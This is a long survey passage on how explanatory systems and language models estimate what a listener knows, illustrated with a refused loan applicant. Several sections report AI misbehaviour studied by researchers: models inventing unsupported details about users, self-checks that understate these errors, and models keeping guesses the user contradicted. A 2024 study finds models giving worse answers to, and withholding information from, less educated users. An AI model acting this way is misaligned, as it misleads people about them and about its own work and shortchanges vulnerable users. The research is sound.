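Many users are neither experts nor novices. *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (Paris, 1988) shows how TAILOR could write for anyone in between by choosing, at each point in the text, the strategy that suited the user better. Someone who understood the magnet and coil but had never heard of a diaphragm could get a process description of the diaphragm and a list of the other parts. This makes TAILOR better at handling patchy knowledge than a system that only classifies users as experts or novices.

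TAILOR still needed information about which parts of a subject the user understood. Neither strategy dealt with misconceptions, so a user with a wrong theory of microphones would read the correct account and have to notice the conflict herself. TAILOR also didn't adapt its vocabulary, so a novice might get the right kind of description in words she didn't know.

The encyclopedias are only indirect evidence that the strategies work. They show what editors consider suitable for children and adults, but not which version readers understand better. Children and adults also differ in more than their knowledge of microphones. An adult novice might follow a list of parts that would confuse a ten-year-old.

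TAILOR needs information about the user's expertise to choose a strategy, and ROMPER relies on an existing model of the user's beliefs. According to Moore and Paris (1992), this kind of work focused largely on how a system could use such a model to give better responses. Getting an accurate model was a separate problem, and some critics doubted that systems needed one at all.

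## How can a system learn a listener's beliefs from the conversation?

The refused loan applicant writes back, "But my debts are only 31% of my income." Her message is evidence about what she knows, even though the lender's system hasn't asked her anything. An applicant who knows the 40% rule would naturally compare 31% with it and object. One who knows that her debts count as 46% would be unlikely to write this. One who knows neither fact might still write it, because 31% doesn't sound like much.

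### Updating on a message

Bayes' rule turns judgements like these into new probabilities. For each set of beliefs the applicant might hold, the system multiplies the probability it gave that set before the message by the chance that someone with those beliefs would write the message. It then divides each product by the sum of the three products, so that the results add up to 1. In the table, R is again the 40% rule and F the 46% total. The chances of the message are invented.

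| What the applicant knows | Probability before | Chance of this message | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R but not F | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.845 |
| F but not R | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 |

The products add up to 0.355, and 0.300 divided by 0.355 is 0.845. The system can now be fairly confident that she knows the rule and needs to hear about the co-signed loan.

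Only the ratios between the chances matter. If all three were a thousand times smaller, the result would be the same. This helps because nobody knows how often applicants write one exact sentence, but a designer might be able to judge that people who know the rule are about three times as likely to write it as people who know neither fact.

A second message can reverse the conclusion drawn from the first. Suppose she then asks, "So what is your limit?", and someone who knows the rule would ask this with probability 0.02, while anyone else would ask it with probability 0.3. The probability that she knows R but not F drops from 0.845 to 0.267, and the probability that she knows neither rises to 0.533. This calculation treats the two messages as separate pieces of evidence. If she wrote both mainly because she was angry, the system would be counting her anger twice.

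*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) describes how a real system could get these chances from a language model. The program lists several things the user might need, tells the model to act as a user with each need in turn, and measures how much probability the model assigns to the real user's reply. It then converts these scores into probabilities. The scores are averages per token (a short piece of text), so the results aren't quite what Bayes' rule would give. With applicants, the results would also depend on how the model plays an applicant with a given belief, and real applicants may write differently.

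*BED-LLM* (2025) reports that a simpler method, giving the model the whole conversation and asking what the user believes, often produces beliefs inconsistent with what the user has already said. *BayesBench* (2026) tested language models on evidence that arrived over many turns. The models often inferred the hidden facts but couldn't reliably turn them into predictions with sensible probabilities. Adding an explicit Bayesian calculation helps with this but requires extra computation on every turn. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) proposes training the language model to imitate a program that does the calculation.

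### What a reply can show

Many replies contain much less information than the applicant's complaint. If she answers an explanation with "OK", and people say "OK" as often when they are lost as when they understand, the probabilities stay the same under Bayes' rule.

Some replies are better evidence than others. Walker (1992), in *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, studied calls to a radio show on which a host called Harry gave financial advice. She noticed that callers and host kept repeating things that both of them already knew. One caller asked whether his mother's income meant that he couldn't claim her as a dependent. Harry said that it did, the caller said "it does", and Harry said so once more. Walker argues that such repetition gives each speaker evidence of what the other has taken in, and she ranks replies by how much they show. If the lender's system tells the applicant that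 it counts the loan she co-signed in full, her reply could be any of these:

| Applicant's reply | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| "Uh-huh." | She was paying attention |
| "In full." | She also heard the words |
| "So my brother's loan counts as mine." | She also understood what they meant |
| "Then I'm over your 40%." | She also drew the conclusion |

The last reply is especially useful because it shows that she knows the rule, which the system hadn't mentioned.

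None of the four shows that the applicant agrees. Harry told a caller named Ruth to put $15,000 into a two-and-a-half-year certificate. She asked whether he meant the full amount, and when he said yes, she answered, "Gee, not at my age." She understood his advice and rejected it. The applicant may likewise understand that the lender counts her brother's loan and still think it has no right to.

"Uh-huh" may also mean only "carry on", because listeners' feedback helps regulate the flow of a conversation, as Buschmeier and Kopp (2018) point out in *Communicative Listener Feedback in Human–Agent Interaction*. A program has to choose some interpretation. The rules for interpreting short replies in *Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue* (2015) treat every plain acknowledgement as acceptance, although the text notes that people sometimes use one just to show that they have understood. A lender's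 system built on these rules would record the applicant as convinced whenever she said "OK", so it could easily overestimate her understanding, as tutors do with their students.

Silence is even harder to interpret. Walker suggests that people who are cooperating raise a disagreement as soon as they notice it, so a speaker can take the lack of an objection as acceptance until something shows otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for callers to a live radio show, who can interrupt. But a loan applicant who never replies to a decision letter may have accepted the decision, given up, or gone to another lender.

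### Asking people how confident they are

A system can avoid ambiguous replies by asking people to rate their confidence in each statement. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) uses such ratings in Persona, a method for estimating a person's beliefs while she argues with a program. Persona starts with a list of possible belief states and assigns them equal probability. After each argument, it uses the person's confidence rating to shift probability towards the states that fit the argument or away from them.

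The worked example has eight states, each with probability 0.125, and two of them fit the program's first argument. The person's rating corresponds to a probability of 0.67 for the argument. Persona therefore assigns a total of 0.67 to the two states that fit, or 0.335 each, and divides the remaining 0.33 among the other six.

Tang and colleagues call this a Bayesian update, but it differs from the calculation for the loan applicant, which combined the new evidence with the old estimate. Persona sets the total for the fitting states to 0.67 whatever it was before, and earlier estimates affect only how that total is divided among them. Philosophers call this Jeffrey conditioning. This method makes sense if the rating is the person's actual degree of belief, since the system then has nothing left to infer about that argument.

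Ratings may not be so accurate, however. According to *prospect theory*, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Persona corrects for this with two settings for each person. One is the rating she gives to a claim she thinks is equally likely to be true or false, and the other is how closely her ratings bunch around that value. In the example, the correction turned a rating of 0.6 into the 0.67. Persona tries 72 combinations of settings and keeps the one that best fits what the person said she believed in earlier rounds.

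To test the method, the researchers recruited 200 people online and kept the data from 184 who passed checks for attention and coherence. An assistant called Blitzcrank argued about whether a fictional venue, Luminara Gardens, would suit a company's team-building event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated Blitzcrank's argument, picked one of three counterarguments, and ranked four perspectives on the venue by how much they agreed with them. Persona then predicted the ranking from the ratings and arguments.

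Tang and colleagues compared it with two simplified versions of itself and with two earlier methods based on work by Anthony Hunter. The table gives the percentage of participants for whom the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of at least 0.75:

| Method | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 37.5% | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| Same correction for everyone | 35.3% | 33.7% | 45.1% |
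| No correction | 32.6% | 38.0% | 45.1% |
| Hunter's first method | 26.1% | 24.5% | 33.7% |
| Hunter's second method | 24.5% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

With four perspectives and no ties, a correlation this high means getting the order exactly right or swapping two adjacent ones. Random guessing would do this one time in six. Persona did much better, but it still failed to reach this correlation for more than half the participants in every round.

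Persona also did significantly better than both of Hunter's methods in every round. The personal correction seems to add little. Persona was significantly better than its simplified versions in rounds two to four, sometimes only just, but not in round five. It was no better than the version without any correction at estimating how strongly people believed each argument.

These results come from real people, which is rare in this research. But the researchers ran Persona on recorded conversations, so it never chose what Blitzcrank said, and the results don't show that better estimates lead to better explanations. Participants also rated every argument and picked their replies from a menu, while the applicant writes ordinary English. Tang and colleagues leave translating between English and logic to future work.

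### Estimating from reactions

Few people would rate every sentence of an explanation. In *SNAPE-PM*, Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025) built a program that works with whatever reactions the listener gives. It explains Quarto, a board game in which your opponent chooses the piece you place. The listener can click a positive or negative smiley, type a question, or do nothing.

SNAPE-PM estimates four things about the listener, each as low, medium or high. *Expertise* is what she knew beforehand, and *cognitive load* is how much of her working memory the explanation takes up. *Attentiveness* is how likely she is to take in what the program tells her. *Cooperativeness* is how willing she is to speak up when she doesn't understand. The program stores these estimates in a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a set of linked probabilities that it updates at every step, starting from the previous step's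 result.

SNAPE-PM raises its estimate of a listener's expertise after positive reactions, because people who considered themselves experts gave more of them in an earlier study by the same group. It treats frequent reactions of any kind as a sign of attentiveness, typed questions as a sign of cooperativeness, and slow typing with many deletions as a sign of high cognitive load. It also records how well the listener seems to understand each fact about the game, much as an overlay does.

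After each reaction, the program plans again using a *Markov decision process*, a model of a series of choices in which each action brings some reward and leads to new situations with known probabilities. The program can introduce a fact, return to an earlier one, or answer a question, and it has several ways to do each. For example, it can state plainly that the opponent picks your piece, or contrast this with chess, where you pick your own. The comparison should help experts more, and with the published settings it becomes the better choice once the listener's estimated expertise passes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

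Robrecht and colleagues tested the program only on simulated listeners. They created five, named after Harry Potter characters, and ran 140 explanations with each. Hermione reacted at 90% of steps, almost always positively, and her explanations took 135 steps on average. Neville reacted nearly as often but mostly negatively, and his explanations took 482. The program mostly introduced new facts to Hermione and spent more of its time going over old ones with Neville.

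This shows that the program adapts, but not that adapting helps. The simulated listeners reacted at random with fixed probabilities, whatever the program told them, so a better explanation couldn't have improved their reactions. The researchers also built in their own assumptions about which kinds of statement suit experts. All four listeners with steady habits got more comparisons than plain statements, including two whose estimated expertise averaged slightly below 0.5. One of them, Harry, was supposed to be unfamiliar with games.

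The program also couldn't distinguish a quiet expert from someone who knows less. Ron and Hermione are both meant to be experts on board games, but Ron reacts at only 40% of steps, and the program put his expertise at 0.61 on average and hers at 0.79. The fifth listener, Luna, changed her behaviour every 30 steps. While she was reacting often, the program quickly detected that she had begun to struggle, but it took much longer to detect her recovery while she was mostly silent.

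Real people may give the system even less feedback than the simulated listeners, who asked questions or commented at 10% to 40% of steps. In small studies that Robrecht and colleagues cite, human listeners did so at rates of up to 60% when a person was explaining, but no more than about 10% when the explainer was a program.

### Planning for a state the system can't see

SNAPE-PM plans as though its average estimate of the listener were correct. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, takes the uncertainty into account. It has the same actions, rewards and probabilities, but the planner has only clues about the true situation. It keeps a probability for each possible situation and chooses the action with the best expected result across all of them. If the listener is probably attentive but might be exhausted, the planner can choose an explanation that suits either state.

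Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, used a POMDP in COMPASS, a system that explains plans for teams of robots and people, such as who does the plumbing on a building site. The hidden states are the listener's levels of attention and understanding. COMPASS estimates them from another program's guesses and from figures on how often those guesses are wrong. It then chooses the explanation's level of detail, tone and format, and includes these choices in the instructions for a language model that writes the text.

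The rewards depend on how often people with the same profile (AI expert, domain expert or non-expert) have accepted such explanations before, with a deduction if the style doesn't suit the listener's likely state. In the demonstration, AI experts at first accept 29 explanations written as paragraphs and reject 8. Later the totals reach 34 accepted and 57 rejected, so the estimated acceptance rate falls from 77% to 38%, and COMPASS switches to step-by-step lists. When an expert logs in after a long day, COMPASS predicts low attention and writes short bullet points.

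Vázquez and colleagues scripted this demonstration and didn't build the program that guesses at attention and understanding. They assume one will be available, and cite research on estimating such states from eye movements, heart rate and the way people use a system.

The COMPASS study had 32 human participants: 15 AI experts, 4 experts in finance or management, and 13 others. Each read an explanation intended for their group, rated its detail, tone and format from 1 to 5, chose the settings they would prefer, and rated a second explanation written to match. They did this for a building site and for a farm. The second rating was higher than the first in 85 of the 192 pairs, lower in 53 and the same in 54. But participants picked the new settings themselves, so the study didn't test whether COMPASS can work out what they need. Participants also answered different questions in the two ratings,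 first how appropriate the explanation was and then whether the new one was better.

A correct estimate of a listener's beliefs helps only if the explanation reflects it. In a second survey, five computer scientists tried to tell which group each of 72 explanations was for. They recognised explanations meant for non-experts only 37% of the time in the building-site case and 23% in the farm case, perhaps because the plans were full of terms like "Pareto optimality".

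COMPASS also estimates states such as "low understanding", which are different from beliefs. That label could describe an applicant who doesn't know the 40% rule or one who doesn't know the 46% total, and switching to bullet points or a friendlier tone would not help the system choose which fact to include. SNAPE-PM at least keeps a record of each fact. Persona is the only one of the three systems whose estimates have been checked against what real people said they believed.

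### Remembering earlier conversations

All of these estimates would be easier if the system had interacted with the listener before. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a household robot keep a memory of its interactions with each user and use it to guess which part of its reasoning will be new to that user.

In their example, a robot has put a birthday cake on the patio, and its owner asks why. The cake has to stay cool, it is too big for the fridge, and the weather outside is cold. The robot's memory gives each fact the most support if the owner told the robot about it, less if the robot knows she has seen it, and less still if she has merely agreed with it in the past. The robot explains its decision with the least supported fact. The owner hasn't been outside, so it tells her that the patio is cold. If she had known about the weather but had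 never seen how big the cake was, it would tell her that the cake is too big for the fridge.

Earlier work contains related ideas. Miller mentions a formal model of explanatory dialogue by Arioua and Croitoru that includes "understanding stores", which record what each party already understands. Spillner and colleagues add a way to rank facts when nobody knows for certain what the user understands, but they haven't tested it with users.

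A lender could use such a memory too. If it refused the same applicant two years ago and explained the 40% rule then, it has some reason to leave the rule out this time. But the record shows only what the lender told her, and she may have forgotten it. The robot's memory also counts a lack of objections as support for a rule, so it has the same problem with silence. Spillner and colleagues point out that a user can also change her mind about something she once agreed with.

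### When the true belief isn't on the list

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the belief states on the system's list. Suppose the applicant knows the 40% rule but is certain that a loan she co-signed isn't her debt. She would also write that her debts are only 31% of her income, and the system would assign a probability of 0.845 to her merely lacking a fact. If she keeps insisting on the 31%, that probability may rise further.

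Adding the misconception to the list helps a little. If the system had assigned the misconception 0.1 of the 0.5 probability for applicants who know R but not F, the same message would raise that 0.1 to 0.169. The message still can't separate the two kinds of applicant, because both are equally likely to write it, but the system would account for the possibility of a misconception. It could also reserve some probability for "none of these". The emotional support program does something similar when it checks for signs that its list lacks an important interpretation.

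A misleading reply can also remove the true state from the list. In *Providing personalized Explanations*, Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023) describe conversations in which the listener marks each step of an explanation as understood or not, and the explainer crosses out every belief state that doesn't fit. They prove that the explainer can eventually succeed if the listener answers truthfully and the explainer knows some explanation the listener would understand. If the applicant claims out of embarrassment to know the rule, the explainer crosses out the true state and cannot restore it. A method that only lowers the state's probability can recover when she later asks what the limit is.

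Truthful answers can also be ambiguous. If the applicant doesn't understand the 46% figure, she won't understand the conclusion that follows from it either. Luo and colleagues' explainer therefore can't determine whether she could have drawn the conclusion if she had understood the figure, so it doesn't use what she said about the conclusion.

Persona also assumes that the program and the person use the same vocabulary. In the loan example they may not. The applicant uses "my debts" to mean only her own loans, so her 31% and the lender's 46% can both be right. A system that assumes a shared vocabulary would treat the two figures as a disagreement about a number and might start checking her arithmetic.

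Finally, the designers have to write the list before the conversation starts, and the listener may not yet know what she wants explained. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) cites an argument by Rohlfing and colleagues that the two sides work out what is missing as they talk. The applicant might begin by disputing a percentage, learn about the co-signed loan, and then want to know why a lender would count a loan that her brother has always paid on time. An estimate of whether she knows R or F would not have prepared the system for that question.

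## What do language models assume about the people they explain to?

Suppose the lender has a chat model such as Claude or ChatGPT write to refused applicants. The model probably won't have a record of whether this applicant knows the 40% rule. Chat models usually write from the conversation alone, without a separate user model, unless their makers have added a memory feature. Their guesses about the reader show in their wording. If the letter explains what co-signing means but uses "debt-to-income ratio" without a definition, the model has in effect assumed that she knows what the ratio is but not what co-signing means.

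Some guesses are much more specific. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an account of research by Anthropic, describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replying in Russian to an unhappy message written in English. The message, sent at three in the morning, mentioned a mother asleep in the next room and a glass of vodka. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences showed that, even before the word "vodka", Claude had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian.

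### Looking for guesses inside the model

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "user model" for all the inferences a language model makes about its user during a conversation. This is looser than the stored estimate Kass and Finin had in mind, because nobody designed it and nobody can simply look it up. The researchers used a contrived task to make a model state its guesses. A user mentions, for example, that they lift heavy weights at the gym, then asks for the information box from an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The model has to fill in fields such as gender, occupation and religion.

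In 2024, Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues built a dashboard that showed people what a chatbot seemed to assume about them and let them change those assumptions. It relied on *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy after a prompt that asked the model about the user. The probes used to change the model's assumptions were 91% to 96% accurate.

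These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a classifier that used no language model did just as well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that this classifier scored 91% to 98% by counting only words, pairs of words and short strings of letters in the user's messages. The "users" were language models playing roles, and their wording contained plenty of clues. A probe could therefore score this high by picking up the wording, so its accuracy doesn't show whether Llama had formed any belief about the user.

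Changing the internal activity and observing the effect is a better test. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared matched conversations with and without hints about the user's demographic group. In five language models, an internal signal correlated with how much the hints changed the model's recommendations (up to 0.87). Removing the signal could suppress the change, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. But their ability to remove one hint's influence without disturbing another's depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

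Asking a model may not reveal what it assumes about a user. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract beliefs about the user from a model's internal activity, and this worked better than asking the model directly. They give the example of a model that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears.

Models can also be poor at guessing who they are talking to. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested how well Kimi K2.6, a recent Chinese model, could infer users' demographics from their conversations. On an accuracy scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 58.6 for gender, compared with 49.8 for always choosing the most common group. For age it scored 50.5, slightly below the 52.8 for the same strategy. Probes in smaller models generally did badly too. A model can therefore act on a guess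 about the user that is little better than chance.

Most of this research looks for traits such as age or education. Even with perfect knowledge of those traits, the lender wouldn't know whether the applicant realizes that her co-signed loan counts in full.

### Details the user never gave

*Over-inference* means asserting something about a user that the evidence from that user doesn't support. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured it in *The Personalization Mirage* with a test called MirageBench. They wrote or collected profiles of 150 fictional people, each with 15 attributes, and gave language models only three facts about each person. One person is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over his coffee.

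Twelve models then did six writing tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out 143,616 claims about these people and sorted them into four kinds. A claim could restate one of the facts, follow from them by one step of common sense, rest on a stereotype, or have no basis. The last two kinds count as over-inference. A human independently labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude Opus 4.7 95% of the time about whether a claim was over-inference.

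Every model over-inferred in at least 35% of its claims. The lowest rate was 35.1%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the highest was 48.7%, for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The differences between tasks were larger:

| Task | Stereotype | No basis | Total over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
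| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

A model can choose a gift for a rock climber from what he has said, but it has no information about his flat, so it might assume that a software engineer's home has a modern, functional design. Recommendation letters have a different problem, because they should praise specific achievements and none of the three facts provided is one.

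A correct guess still counts as over-inference if the model had no grounds for it, so these percentages don't measure how often the models were wrong. Some tasks also invited guessing. A user who asks what the model thinks her home looks like presumably wants a guess, and the models had instructions to be "specific and personalized".

MirageBench's six tasks are all personalised writing, and none requires a model to explain a decision, so they can't show how often a lender's system would invent things about an applicant. A letter that sticks to the lender's records may leave little room for invention, but the risk grows if the lender also wants the letter to sound personal. The model might then write that the applicant must have forgotten about the co-signed loan, when she remembers it and doesn't think it is her debt.

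Asking the models for personal-sounding text probably accounts for much of the over-inference. When Sun and colleagues asked them only to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found just 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers incorrect. This task was easier because the lists could include the facts themselves, but the difference in error rates is very large.

Each model also checked its own writing for over-inference. Models that reported less of it tended to have more according to the judge (correlation −0.60). This is weak evidence, because there were only 12 models and the plausible range runs from −0.90 to +0.06. Much of the pattern also comes from two small models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, which reported 13% and 20% when the judge found 49% and 45%. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of only −0.33. Even so, a model's report of few unsupported claims is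 not a good reason to choose it. Self-checks were more useful for comparing texts by the same model. For most models, they were fairly good at picking out the texts that the judge rated worse.

Over-inference could do more damage if a system stores its guesses. In a small pilot, the models kept a memory of the user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred details to 125, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed at about 15 because it replaced most of its entries each round. But the pilot had only two fictional users, and the models had instructions to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some growth was to be expected.

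More worryingly, the researchers found no case in the pilot of a model withdrawing a guess because the user had contradicted it. In the second round, GPT-5.5 inferred that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept this entry after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time, even though the instructions allowed it to delete the entry. The pilot had only two users, so we can't tell how common this is.

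### Telling the model who the reader is

A model that is told the reader's level may still fail to write for it. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-Why*, asked GPT-4 to answer 400 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, for adults with three levels of education: elementary school, high school and graduate school. Other people then judged which level each answer suited. They picked the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. They judged most answers to be for high-school readers.

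For comparison, two of the researchers searched the web for explanations at each level for 40 questions, and readers matched 79% of those correctly. This doesn't quite compare GPT-4 with ordinary people, because the researchers knew what the study was testing and could choose the clearest examples from sources as different as a forum for simple explanations and academic journals.

Joshi and colleagues also asked for answers without naming a level. On a standard measure of reading ease, GPT-4's answers were closest to those it had written for high-school readers. Without information about the reader, it seems to have assumed a reader at a middle level.

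In a second experiment, people with different educational backgrounds judged whether an explanation taught them something new that they could connect with what they already knew. The researchers used only questions for which readers had already judged GPT-4's explanations to be at the right level. Physics graduates still found an explanation both informative and meant for their level on only 19% of the questions.

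These human studies used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Current models may match a requested level much better, but they would still need information about which level to use.

### When novices sound like experts

*Passive personalisation* means that a system adapts to the user without the user adjusting anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, tested it with an AI assistant for a business software platform. Users of the platform answered two sets of eight certification questions, with ten minutes for each set. They used the ordinary assistant for one set and a version that adapted to their expertise for the other. The adaptive version gave novices more detail and step-by-step directions, and experts shorter answers with more jargon. The researchers determined each person's expertise from their job and experience, so the assistant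 didn't need to infer it from the conversation.

The study excluded three experts who needed no help, leaving 13 participants. On questions where people consulted the assistant, the average score rose from 58% to 62% with personalisation. Novices and experts did better and intermediate users did worse, but with four or five people in each group, such differences could easily be chance. Participants also found the personalised version slightly more mentally demanding, perhaps because novices got longer answers under time pressure. When four of the novices later compared answers without time pressure, they mostly preferred the personalised ones.

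The study's researchers had asked people not to copy exam questions into the assistant, but novices often did, apparently because they didn't know how to break the problem down. Their messages were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more of the platform's technical terms. A language model that rated expertise from the messages alone gave novices the highest ratings. In the company's earlier data, longer messages and more jargon had been signs of expertise, so an assistant that relied on those signs would have given novices the short, technical answers meant for experts.

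A loan applicant could cause the same confusion by copying a phrase from her refusal letter. "Why does my total debt-to-income ratio exceed your maximum?" sounds like a question from someone who knows about lending, but she may have taken every term from the letter. Li and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the answers.

### What typing adds

How people type may reveal expertise that their words don't. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had 40 students use a chatbot to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business. For each of 1,270 questions, the students rated their own expertise from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert), and the chatbot recorded every keystroke. One student wrote, "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling." From the words alone, a language model classed this student as a novice who wanted an overview, but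 the student's own rating was "expert". The student also typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, which suggested expertise.

ExPerT gives a language model the text of a question and a summary of the person's typing, along with ten earlier questions and ratings from the same person. Its estimates were off by 0.40 points on average. With the text and the ten examples but no typing data, the error was 0.49, so the typing data helped a little. With typing data but no text, the error was 0.79.

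Park and colleagues emphasise a larger improvement, from an error of 1.16 for the best earlier method they tried. That comparison makes ExPerT look better than it should, because more than half the ratings in their data were "novice", so a program that called everyone a novice would have been off by only about 0.95. Much of ExPerT's advantage probably comes from seeing how the same person had rated herself before. It did worse when the examples came from other people, as they would when a new applicant writes to a lender. Another project, PASSING, also found that expertise is hard to infer from a single query.

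Students preferred answers that fitted their level. In a follow-up, 16 of them rated three answers to each of their earlier questions. Answers written without any information about expertise averaged 3.59 out of 5, those based on the student's own rating averaged 4.01, and those based on ExPerT's estimate averaged 3.98. The last two didn't differ significantly, so ExPerT's estimates seem good enough to produce answers people like. The study didn't test what the students learned or whether their self-ratings were accurate.

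Slow typing can also come from tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment. A lender that recorded applicants' keystrokes to choose its wording would collect sensitive information for a small gain.

### Keeping track of what someone else knows

Explaining a refusal requires a model to separate what it knows from what the applicant knows. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ability with 500 short stories. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog Rufus. Deeper in the woods, out of Mark's sight, Rufus finds an injured person. Mark notices only that the stick hasn't come back. The model has to predict whether Mark will look for the dog or call an ambulance.

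Random guessing would score 50%. Claude 4.5 Opus did best of the models, with 69%, and GPT-5.4 scored 61%. Two people who each answered 50 questions averaged 92%. Many of the models behaved as if Mark knew everything in the story.

When the researchers told the models to pay attention to what each character knew, average accuracy rose by nearly 15 percentage points, and the best model reached 85%. This suggests that the models had done poorly partly because they weren't using an ability they had. Some may also have answered by predicting the plot, since somebody usually finds the injured person in a story that mentions one. A designer could put a similar reminder in the lender's instructions, although nobody has shown that the improvement carries over from stories to explanations.

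Models also have difficulty working out what knowledge they share with someone. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) had models play a game in which a player gives a clue about a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players guess the picture. The researchers gave two of the players the same set of stories, which they could use for private hints. When they told GPT-5 that another player had the stories too, 93% of its clues referred to them, compared with only 20% when it had to work this out for itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the stories in both cases, but its written reasoning rarely showed awareness that another player knew them.

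The lender can tell the model what it has already sent the applicant, so the model doesn't have to infer that she has seen the 40% rule.

Failures in games like this can also come from poor communication, even when a model knows what its listener is missing. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used a simulated building task in which three "directors" normally see different sides of a Lego structure and tell a "builder" what to do. When every player could see all the sides, so nobody had to work out what anyone else knew, teams of GPT-5.4-mini agents still had only 46% of the structure right after 20 turns. A builder working alone had 93% right, though it also received suggestions of correct moves.

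### Worse answers for some users

A language model's guess about a user can affect the quality of its answer as well as the style. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) that every model they tested gave worse answers to users with less education, weaker English or both. The drop was largest for people with little formal education who weren't native English speakers. The difference was much smaller for users from outside the United States who had more education. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users.

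The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may be one cause, since it could reward less accurate answers to less educated people. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from their results how large the gap is now. Yan and colleagues' more recent experiments show that hints about a user's demographic group can still change a model's recommendations, though not necessarily for the worse.

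If an applicant writes in hesitant English, the lender could reasonably use shorter sentences, but not leave out the co-signed loan just because that loan is complicated. The lender could test for such omissions before sending any letters by having the model explain the same refusal to applicants described in different ways. The wording might vary, but every version should contain both the 40% rule and the 46% total.

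## Can one explanation work for every listener the system considers possible?

A letter that states both the 40% rule and the 46% total works for all three applicants the lender considers possible, so the lender doesn't need to know which of them is reading it. But a robot's plan may depend on dozens of facts that its user could be wrong about, and if the robot explained them all, she might miss the few that matter. Researchers in automated planning have found a way to search for the shortest explanation that works for everyone on a list of possible listeners.

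### Correcting the listener's picture

The method builds on *model reconciliation*, which Tathagata Chakraborti and others proposed in 2017. The system's model of the problem covers the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. The system also has an estimate of the listener's model, which may differ from its own. It chooses the best plan under its own model, but another plan may look better under the listener's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the listener's model that makes the system's plan the best one there too, and the aim is to find the smallest such set.

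*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) illustrates this with a robot called Fetch, which may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot's plan for moving a block is to pick it up, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. To someone who knows none of this, tucking looks like a wasted step. She only needs to be told that the robot must tuck its arm before it drives.

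That explanation can stop working if she learns more. Suppose she later reads that the robot must also lower its torso before driving. She doesn't know that tucking does this, so she now expects a separate crouching step, and the plan looks wrong again. A longer explanation avoids this by telling her both that the robot must lower its torso and that tucking lowers it. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further true information about the system's model can make it stop working.

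The same idea applies to a loan refusal, even though it isn't a plan, because the corrections have to make the refusal follow from what the applicant believes. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, similarly uses model reconciliation to explain why a planning problem has no solution.

The corrections must agree with the system's own model, so the system can't invent a convenient reason, but it can still pass on mistakes in that model. If the lender's records are out of date, the corrections will be too.

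The 2021 paper also reports two studies with people, both about a robot's route through a damaged building. In the first, 22 people explained routes to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's outdated map. Those with no limit mostly marked every difference between the maps. Those who had to use as little information as possible mostly marked only the changes needed to show that the route was the best one.

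In the other study, 27 people had the outdated map and judged whether the robot's route was the shortest. They could ask for an explanation in exchange for a small point penalty, and those who did were usually right about the route. But they didn't ask in about 40% of the cases where their map showed a better route, possibly because they hadn't noticed it. Model reconciliation normally assumes that the listener can work out the best plan from what she believes, but people often can't.

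### From one listener to a set

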